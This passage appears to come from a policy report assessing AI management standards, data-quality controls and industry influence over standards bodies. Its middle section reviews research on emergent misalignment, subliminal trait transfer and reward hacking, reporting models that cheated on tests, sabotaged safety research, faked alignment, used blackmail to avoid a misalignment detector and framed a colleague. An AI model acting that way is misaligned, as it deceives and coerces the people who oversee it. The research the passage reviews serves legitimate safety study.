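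Adams also found that many of the companies hadn't introduced their controls yet but planned to. Those with certificates for quality or information security thought it would be enough to update their existing controls, because new ones would need significant investment. Few had added to their existing monitoring, and some monitored their AI systems only ad hoc. More encouragingly, many piloted their systems before releasing them to the public. Early adopters of any standard are likely to have unfinished work, so this doesn't prove that they will implement it badly. But these conditions do look like those under which the weaker facilities in Aravind and Christmann's study got their certificates.

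### When the law rewards conformity

Laws can give companies another reason to follow the standard. Under Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, a company accused of breaking the law could cite its conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as part of an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the accusation is true. Dhiman reports that Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026.

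Rewarding conformity with legal protection makes sense if it usually reduces harm, as it did for air pollution. But the reward also attracts companies that want the protection more than the management system, and they are the most likely to do the minimum. A legislature could limit this danger by also requiring specific evidence, such as the results of tests for the harm the law is meant to prevent.

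The EU treats the standard more cautiously because, as AIQI Consortium explains, the EU's AI Act focuses on the safety of individual AI systems. Europe adopted the standard in 2026, making it a national standard in more than 30 countries, but *ISO/IEC 42001*, an introduction from the Estonian standards body EVS, says the standard doesn't replace laws or regulations. A developer with a certificate still has to show that each high-risk system meets the act.

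### The case for a management system

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 could say that this criticism faults the standard for lacking content it was never meant to supply. The standard applies to hospitals, banks and sole traders as well as to frontier developers, and a list of tests that suited one would be useless to another. ISO/IEC deliberately avoided specific guidance on management processes for this reason, and left companies to combine the standard with others. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would also go out of date long before a committee could revise it.

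The standard creates duties to which a company can attach tests. Suppose a developer adds its own control, which requires an independent team to test every model before release for how well it can attack a dummy network, and forbids the release of any model that scores above a certain level. Once the control is in the statement of applicability, it has an owner, and the team has to keep records. Internal auditors can check that the tests took place, and senior managers have to review how the system is performing. If a product manager skips the test to meet a deadline, the company has to correct the failure and deal with its cause, and the certification body may find out at the next annual visit. A developer could add the commitments from its frontier safety policy in the same way.

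This is a strong argument, because companies in a hurry tend to drop tests that nobody has a duty to run. A company can break a public promise to test models more quietly than it can skip a control that an outside auditor checks every year. The older research on ISO 14001 also fits the argument, since the standard seems to have worked where companies had firm limits to meet.

It is an argument for adding the tests, but the standard lets the developer decide whether to add them. A company that finds its hacking test inconvenient can also remove it. It would have to justify the change in writing, and an auditor might question the reason, but the company could first revise its risk criteria so that the test no longer seemed necessary.

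Customers can make it harder for a developer to drop safety requirements. A government department buying an AI system could require a certificate whose scope includes the training of the model, and ask to see the risk criteria and the statement of applicability. It could also write the hacking test and the maximum score into the contract. The developer would then have to treat them as external requirements and would need the department's agreement to drop them.

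## Can checks on data catch misalignment and unexpected capabilities?

A developer that didn't want a hacking test in its contract might instead offer the customer proof that it had trained the model on accurate, complete and well-documented data. CDMC+AI relies heavily on the idea that good data leads to a trustworthy model. Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments on how training shapes a model's behaviour. The results clearly show that data affects what a model does, but it is much less clear that the usual data-quality scores can predict what it will do, or that a lineage record will help to explain a fault once somebody has noticed it.

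### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Companies often adapt a finished model by *fine-tuning* it, or training it a little more on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Models that Betley's team fine-tuned on secure code showed no such misalignment.

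Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where training a model on one narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. The measured rate depends a lot on which questions the model is asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked to show the effect, but only 6% on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance.

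OpenAI researchers reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight more subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. Models fine-tuned on either kind of wrong answer became misaligned, but models fine-tuned on correct answers didn't. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and reviewers are more likely to miss them.

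Wang and colleagues' explanation starts with *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and, in doing so, to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. The researchers split GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million components and looked for those that became more active after bad fine-tuning. One of these is normally active when the model processes toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models removed most of the misalignment. On this account, bad car advice is the sort of thing a villain would give, so training on it makes the model act like a villain in other ways too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* adds that behaving badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution for a model to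 learn than behaving badly on only one task.

The effect also appears in smaller models that anyone can download. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four such models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice about the same subjects. The makers of the harmful-advice dataset had already removed overtly harmful answers and any that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) also showed that training data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

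### Five checks on the insecure code

Suppose a supplier offers a software company Betley's insecure dataset for fine-tuning a programming assistant, without mentioning the security weaknesses. The company's data team applies the checks it uses for customer records to this dataset and, for comparison, to a second one with similar requests and secure answers. If all the programs run, the results might look like this.

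| Check | What the team asks | Insecure dataset | Secure dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does each program run and do what the user requested? | Pass | Pass |
| Completeness | Does each of the 6,000 requests have an answer? | Pass | Pass |
| Timeliness | Does the code suit the current version of Python? | Pass | Pass |
| Ownership | Is a named person responsible for the dataset? | Pass | Pass |
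| Lineage | Is there a record of where the requests and answers came from? | Pass | Pass |

The two datasets get the same marks, yet one of them misaligned GPT-4o and the other didn't.

The accuracy check has the best chance of telling the datasets apart, but the team would have to define accuracy differently. A customer's address is accurate if the customer lives there. No equivalent fact makes a program accurate, so the team has to decide which properties count. If the team had included security, an ordinary code scanner would probably have flagged much of the insecure dataset within minutes. The team would then have rejected the dataset as bad code, without knowing anything about misalignment.

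A lineage check could also help, if someone read the record instead of just confirming that it existed. Betley's team adapted the dataset from work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who deliberately trained models to write vulnerable code. Anyone who looked up that source would have had good reason to stop. Checks on completeness, timeliness and ownership would not have helped, however careful.

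Wang and colleagues next mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. A rule that at least 95% of answers must be correct would have kept out both mixtures. But experts would have to judge thousands of answers to apply it, including subtly wrong ones, which is far more work than matching records against a source. The rule also might not be strict enough. The toxic component became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the model's answers still seemed fine. The researchers also note that earlier work on data poisoning changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions than 25%.

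### Data with nothing wrong in it

Some datasets misalign models without containing any errors. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to open-ended questions about taste, in which the assistant said it liked unpopular things, such as unpopular music and architecture. Afterwards, an average of 15.9% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Woodruff found notably less misalignment after training on popular tastes, and saw the same pattern in a second model, Qwen2.5-32B. This is a short research note, but it describes a dataset that an accuracy check would miss, because unpopular tastes aren't factual errors. A safety filter would have nothing to remove either.

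*Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is even harder to detect. They gave a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and then had this "teacher" continue lists of random numbers. After removing anything that could refer to the trait, they fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the numbers. This "student" became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although its fine-tuning data never mentioned owls. In other experiments the trait was misalignment.

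van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with three small models and added new traits. Each student learned from 10,000 number sequences. One Qwen student trained on ordinary numbers mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians. A student whose teacher had been told to love Trump did so in about 78%. The researchers also trained a simple statistical classifier to tell a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing, so this kind of check would have noticed almost nothing.

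The effect is inconsistent. Some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, and one of the three models, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappears when researchers retrain all of a model's weights. It appears with LoRA, a very common method that takes less computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Even with LoRA, the effect depends on context. In one test, a student with a hidden preference for wolves named them in 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it had none. Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to pass on a trait, though a company that fine-tunes with LoRA and never changes its standing instructions would meet the conditions for it.

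Ordinary text, like numbers, can pass traits from one model to another. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a small OpenAI model picked up its teacher's favourite animal from faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, despite aggressive filtering. Only two of the five traits transferred strongly, and slight differences in meaning may have survived the filter.

Of the five data checks, only lineage would help here. The numbers would pass the other four, because they are correctly formatted, complete and new, and they have an owner. If the lineage record included the teacher's instructions, a reviewer would see that the teacher had been told to love owls. But if the teacher was misaligned and nobody knew, the record would show only which model had produced the numbers, and the developer would have to test that model to learn more.

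### When the fault lies in the reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so what the model learns depends largely on the scoring. Because the model generates most of its training material during training, a data team has no finished dataset to check beforehand.

Wang and colleagues showed this with o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. Using requests from four subject areas, they trained one version with a grader that rewarded accurate answers and another with a grader that rewarded inaccurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers caused significant misalignment in many of the subject areas. Both versions were trained on the same kinds of request, so a check on those requests would have given no reason to prefer one version to the other.

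A developer is unlikely to reward wrong answers on purpose but can easily do so by accident. *Reward hacking* is when a model gets a high score without doing the task, as when the programming assistant in the first section tampered with its tests. Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that reward hacking can lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. They trained models on programming tasks with loopholes. After learning to exploit the loopholes, the models also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developer's aims.

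In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected results into its code. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it was cheating nearly every time by the end. The researchers then put it in new situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misalignment. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand the model's role. Misalignment rose as the cheating began, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

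An accuracy check might have caught the wrong tests that Jose and Stastny had planted, but it would have been less likely to catch the loopholes in the software that ran the tests. Closing the loopholes made the trained models less misaligned. The researchers got a similar improvement by leaving the loopholes open and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Another team found no benefit from this instruction on the models it tested. None of the usual data-quality measures would register the instruction, although it made a large difference to Jose and Stastny's result.

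These experiments do make cheating unusually easy. Anthropic's team gave its models hints about the loopholes, as did Jose and Stastny. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, it showed no misalignment on their main test, although it deceived people more and was more inclined to sabotage oversight. But few rewards are perfect, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes how reward hacking can arise in otherwise well-behaved models when training optimizes an imperfect reward strongly enough.

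Models can also pick up hidden traits through rewards. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a model on scores from a judge that had a hidden preference, and the model acquired the preference. The model no longer acquired it when they removed only the difference between that judge's scores and an ordinary judge's. A company that wanted to check for this would have to treat the scores as data, and would then have the same problem as with the random numbers.

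### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Controlling data works much better when the aim is to keep particular knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The researchers trained some models on all the data and others after removing documents related to biological threats.

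Their filter began with a list of suspicious terms. Documents that contained at least two of them went to a small classifier, which labeled the content as dangerous or ordinary biology. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining text. Even the version with the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

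The filtered models did as well as the others on general knowledge, but scored no better than chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related biology. Their knowledge of the subject stayed low for up to 10,000 training steps when researchers fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

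This is the strongest evidence that controls on data can make a model safer, but the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering would give less protection to a model with a search engine. None of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. The models were also small, and the tests measured harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

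Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried something similar on a far more capable model. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed about twice as many tasks, but it still scored far above its predecessor's 33%.

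These results probably differ because they involve different types of ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in only a small share of documents, such as how a particular virus behaves. Hacking draws on a general understanding of software, and a developer can't remove ordinary code and manuals without ruining the model's ability to program.

Filtering is also a poor defence against unexpected abilities, because someone must first choose which subject to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of terms from about 24,000 biology documents. Both they and Moonshot learned how well their filters had worked by testing the models, not by counting the documents removed, a figure that would have looked reassuring for Kimi K3.1 Pro too.

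### Teaching good conduct

Developers can also add data they hope will improve behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehaviour to about zero on one test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but did not improve its results in separate audits.

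A data-quality review would probably have favoured the less effective dataset. Reviewers judge data partly by whether it is fit for purpose, and examples that closely match the test look like a better fit than advice for other people. Only the audits showed that the advice worked better.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. They hoped this would let the model learn to cheat without becoming misaligned in other ways. The training seemed to work, since the model defended the idea in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The researchers think the documents may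 have strengthened the link between cheating and bad character instead of breaking it as intended.

The two teams had different aims, so their results don't contradict each other. Both results show that data can change a model's character as well as its knowledge. But Jose and Stastny wrote their documents carefully, checked that the model had absorbed them, and still got the opposite of what they wanted.

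### Why quality scores don't predict behaviour

A data-quality score predicts behaviour only if models trained on high-scoring data behave better than models trained on low-scoring data, reliably enough for a company to act on the difference. None of these studies tested completeness, timeliness or ownership in this way. The evidence for correctness is better. In every subject Wang and colleagues tried, training on correct answers produced aligned models and training on incorrect answers produced misaligned ones.

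Human ratings also seem to help a little. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) made two datasets from questions on an online chemistry forum, one with the highest-rated answer to each question and one with the lowest-rated. The low-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the high-rated ones caused some too, so a company that accepted only the highest-rated answers would still have had some misalignment.

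A score for the data also leaves out the model and the training method, and both can matter more than the data. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on the same 13 datasets and asked each more than 3,000 questions. They measured the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B. The other six models' averages still ranged from 0.079 to 0.306.

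The same model trained on the same dataset can end up aligned or misaligned, depending on when training stops. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the largest models they tested, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, in about 40 steps of 128 examples each. In one run, the model had learned 93% of the task after eight steps and was still aligned, but by the end it was badly misaligned. The dataset's quality score would have been the same whether the developer stopped early or late.

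Schreiber and Goldstein see this as grounds for optimism, because a developer can test the model every few steps and stop in time. They also found the effect less common than earlier work had suggested. Only two of their 12 open models, both very large, became misaligned in each of two runs. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a similar result with six smaller models. After fine-tuning on bad advice mixed with ordinary conversation, only one showed significant misalignment, at 18%. This should reassure companies that fine-tune small models on mostly good data. But it doesn't help the case for quality scores, because it means a bad dataset is often harmless and a company can't tell which of its models the data will harm.

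Experts haven't done much better than the scores. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* mentions a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict that narrow training would have such broad effects. A data team with a list of quality metrics is therefore unlikely to foresee them.

### Tracing a fault to its source

Lineage records serve a more modest purpose than quality scores. Suppose a bank's assistant starts recommending reckless investments after an update, and the lineage record shows that the only new training data was 6,000 answers about personal finance. Staff can retrain the previous version without those answers, using the same settings, and see whether the recommendations stop. This test would require the previous version, the exact dataset and the training settings, which the bank would have if it applied CDMC+AI's lineage control thoroughly.

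*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows why it is useful to keep the data itself as well as a description of it. In its experiments, a handful of good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost instantly. The researchers later traced most of this effect to a difference in answer length. After they equalised the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. A typical lineage record lists a dataset's source, owner and licence, but not the average length of its answers. A stored copy lets investigators measure any property they later suspect matters.

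Finding the cause is harder when it might lie anywhere in the pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the components behind misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on those documents didn't reliably make it misaligned. But training on the same content changed its behaviour after a language model had rewritten it as questions and answers, which suggests that the form of the text mattered as well as the theme.

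They had to use a stand-in for the real pretraining data, which the models' developers haven't disclosed. A developer with a full lineage record could search the real data and might do better, but would probably still struggle with subliminal learning. *Data attribution* methods estimate which training examples caused a behaviour, and *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that they can't reliably filter out subliminal learning.

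So lineage plausibly helps investigators, especially after a small and recent change, but none of these studies compared investigations with and without a lineage record. The record would also have to cover more than data. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, a record of the data alone would have led investigators to 103 programming problems, but the loopholes were in the software that ran the tests. Under CDMC+AI, a company could count its reward programs and graders as sensitive assets and keep every version of them.

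Once investigators know the cause of misalignment, they may be able to repair the model with little additional training. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Almost none of its answers were misaligned afterward. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well. They warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

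## Who drafts the extensions, and how much does industry shape them?

Data-quality scores predict a model's behavior poorly, yet CDMC+AI gives them a central place. Perhaps data specialists wrote the framework and kept to the subject they know. Critics of industry-led standards suspect that companies join drafting groups to keep the rules vague and cheap to follow. A list of participants can't settle which explanation is right, because a company can attend every meeting without influencing the text.

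The extended standards come from a membership association, an industry coalition that works with government, a public agency, and the formal standards bodies, which have an international AI committee and a European one.

| Drafting body | Who takes part | Who writes | Who decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM Association | People from banks and technology companies who ask to join | A working group and its leaders | The group, apparently without a formal vote | A draft open for comments |
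| Cyber Risk Institute | Over 100 financial firms and trade associations, with public agencies | The coalition and contributors such as KPMG | Participants, by consensus | The finished framework, free of charge |
| NIST | Anyone who comments on a draft | NIST staff | NIST | Outlines, drafts and final texts, free of charge |
| ISO/IEC (committee SC 42) | Experts from national standards bodies | An editor and a working group | National bodies, by vote | Titles and samples; the full text costs money |
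| CEN-CENELEC (committee JTC 21) | Experts from national standards bodies | An editor and a working group | National bodies, by vote, then the European Commission | A newsletter, progress summaries, and drafts at the public enquiry stage |

### Banks and data companies at the EDM Association

The cloud framework behind CDMC+AI began with technology suppliers and their customers. A-Team Insight's *EDM Council Launches Cloud Data Management Work Group* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud and Microsoft Azure among the first participants, along with more than 20 financial firms. Morgan Stanley and the data company Refinitiv co-chaired the group, and the consultancy Capco managed the project. EDM Council's *AI, Data & Analytics Controls (ADAC) Workgroup* credits the 2021 framework to the council and eight companies: Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, the London Stock Exchange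 Group (LSEG), Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the data company Snowflake.

For the AI extension, EDM Council names only Standard Chartered, UBS, JPMorgan and Databricks. Oli Bage, LSEG's head of architecture for data and analytics, leads the group with Lexy Kassan. Anyone can ask to join the Monday meetings, and EDM Council links to the draft as a Google document for comments. The formal standards bodies are much less open with their early drafts.

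Some of these companies have a commercial interest in which controls the standard includes. A company that sells cataloguing software, for example, benefits from a control that requires a catalogue of every model, but not from one that requires tests for dangerous abilities. Such vendors have a reason to favour data controls, although they may also believe in what they sell.

The association has since set up a second group, which is writing general guidance on AI governance. According to the EDM Association's *AI Governance Working Group*, the group's leaders are Prashant Singh, who directs applications and data platforms at Metropolitan Commercial Bank; Mario Cantin, chief executive and "Chief Data Strategist" of a company called Prodago; and Stella Cabrera of the association. Three of the group's four stated aims concern data management or the association's own frameworks.

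The group's timetable for 2026 began with three review sessions on defining AI governance and matching its terms to DCAM and CDMC. The next topic combined risk, regulation, standards, fairness, ethics, safety and AI quality, and had two sessions, on 25 March and 15 April. Operating models and performance indicators also got two sessions. The group's tracker still lists the combined topic as "Planned", though the tracker may be out of date.

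Two sessions could be enough to review an expert's good draft on safety, but not for data managers to learn how to test for unintended abilities, especially with six other subjects to discuss.

### The Cyber Risk Institute and NIST

The Cyber Risk Institute drew on a much larger group. KPMG says the participants ranged from community banks and credit unions to multinational banks, insurers and investment firms. They worked under the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, and its AI Executive Oversight Group. KPMG also credits public agencies, above all NIST, with a "pivotal role". KPMG helped write the framework and sells services to firms that adopt it, so it has reasons to describe the process favourably.

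Apart from the agencies, every type of participant on KPMG's list is a financial firm or a trade association. Because small credit unions and global banks have different interests, a coalition that includes both is less likely to write rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow. But neither group represents loan applicants who are wrongly turned down by a lending model.

NIST works differently because its own staff write the text and no outsider has a vote. For its overlays, it published a concept paper and then an outline, and invited readers to propose controls. Anyone can comment on the same terms, but a company like Microsoft can pay people to read every draft. NIST can also ignore a popular comment it thinks is wrong, which is harder for a group that needs its members' consent.

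### How a European standard gets legal force

In formal standards organizations, national bodies such as France's AFNOR and Britain's BSI appoint experts to working groups, which draft the text. The national bodies then vote on it. ISO and IEC write their AI standards this way in a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021.

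JTC 21 matters more than most committees because some of its documents are *harmonised standards*, which the European Commission requests in support of an EU law. Authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the parts of the law that the standard covers, which is called a *presumption of conformity*. For example, a company that sells a hiring model in Europe and follows the harmonised standard on quality management can point to it if a regulator asks questions. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to show in some other way that it meets the law.

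A draft standard goes through several checks before it has legal effect. After the working group agrees on a text, anyone can comment on it through the national bodies during a public enquiry. The national bodies vote, and the Commission checks the result against the AI Act. The standard gains legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and the European Parliament or a member state can still object after that.

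### Who sits on JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish JTC 21's membership. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whom other members' posts described as taking part, and a few from conference profiles and similar pages. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies (together 55%). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%).

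The group acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it couldn't confirm every person's membership. It sees no reason to expect a bias in who advertises their role, but I think there probably is one, since consultants can win clients by mentioning the committee and civil servants can't. The Commission put the membership at more than 200. If 57 people were missing from the list, the industry share would fall to 39% if none of them worked for a company or consultancy, and rise to about 68% if all of them did.

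The European Commission's statements about JTC 21's membership seem to conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as acknowledging in January 2025 that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In February 2026, the Commission reported that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. That figure came from a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or who counted as independent.

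That category could explain most of the disagreement. If the 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list described themselves as independent, the corporate share would drop from 55% to 38%, and everyone else would make up 62%. A consultant who isn't employed by the industry may still get all their income from it, so a useful count would have to include consultants' clients.

Employees of the technology giants were also a small minority on the list. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on it, Amazon had two and Google at least one. These 15 people made up about a tenth of the total. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies.

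Who writes the text and who votes on it matter more than how many people attend. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the subject closely and at most five write the text. Large companies can also join the national body of every country where they have a branch. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, described an expert from one country defending a comment by an expert from another when both worked for the same company.

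Industry holds more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch national committees, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count. Only two of Britain's 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A delegation's leader must present the position the national committee agreed on, but can help shape it beforehand.

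Corporate Europe Observatory found SC 42 even more corporate, though on weaker evidence. A Huawei vice president chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. The Observatory's only figures on overall participation came from a 2004 study of ISO standards in general, which is too old to be much use here.

### What civil society pays to take part

EU law gives four organisations the right to take part in standards work on behalf of small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they can't vote. The Commission pays them grants, which average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). These grants have to cover standards of every kind, including toys, machinery and AI.

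A person from one non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. Experts usually pay for their own travel. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that consolidating comments while attending the meetings was a full-time job. Taking part in SC 42 as well would roughly double the resources needed, according to Dornier, and the four organisations have no automatic right to join it. An organisation that can afford only the European meetings may find that SC 42 has already written much of the text.

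Still, these groups lead some of the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness and publishes its newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Commission. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), for example, listed the dates of the committee's November meeting in Copenhagen and announced a report on it for the next issue. A summary written after a meeting is helpful, but it doesn't show which company asked for which change.

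### Should the names and minutes be public?

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes.

The Commission replied that it didn't hold the experts' affiliations. The internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from identifying one another. The Commission also argued that releasing working documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. Its own advisory groups have strict rules on conflicts of interest, but it said that applying them to the committee would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of technical knowledge it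 needs.

This is a good reason not to ban companies, but it does little to justify keeping their names secret. CEN and CENELEC would lose very little revenue by publishing a list of employers, because people don't buy standards to find out who attended the meetings.

In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged it to press for more openness and made several suggestions, which leave it to the Commission to act.

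### Late standards and the pressure to hurry

The Commission wanted the AI standards finished in 2025, but by late 2026 only EN 18286, on quality management, had taken effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July as the first in a broader suite of standards supporting the AI Act. The Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

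People involved disagree about why the work is so late. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that an argument over whether to reuse ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected large technology companies of stalling to keep the work at ISO, where they have more influence. The interviewees offered no documents showing intent, and the delay could equally have come from honest disagreement over a difficult text.

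For a while, companies stood to gain from delays to the standards. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains that the Commission proposed applying the rules for high-risk systems only once standards and other support were available. Under that proposal, a slow committee could have postponed the legal duties of companies whose own employees sat on it. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the act takes full effect.

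Hurrying also has drawbacks, mainly for small organisations. Prickett reports in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* that CEN and CENELEC announced measures in October 2025 to speed up publication. A multinational can assign more staff to meet a shorter deadline, but a consumer group with only one specialist may miss its chance to comment if that person is ill during the comment period. Delay hurts small companies, though, because they are waiting for a standard that would tell them how to comply, so civil society and small business may disagree about how fast the process should move.

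The Commission can put pressure on the committee because the act lets it write its own *common specifications* if the standards fall short. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so yet, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### The same firms in many coalitions

Companies have also formed coalitions on AI security outside the formal standards bodies. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, counted their members and found Google and Microsoft in ten each and Anthropic in eight. It pointed out that these companies also operate frontier models.

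The membership of one prominent coalition fits this pattern. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* lists Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI, NVIDIA and eight others besides Google. For the other initiatives, the claim rests on Zenity's count, which attaches caveats to some entries because the initiatives are work streams within larger ones or because the evidence of participation is weak. Counting a coalition and its work streams separately would overstate how widely a few members participate.

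Each of the Coalition for Secure AI's dozens of sponsors has one vote on official documents, according to Zenity, which is a member. Google therefore doesn't have a dominant vote, though it and Cisco each have a co-chair. Zenity also writes that taking part in standards work gives a security vendor's guidance more weight with customers. If other companies join for the same reason, some of those memberships are closer to marketing than to lobbying.

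### Evidence of influence on the text

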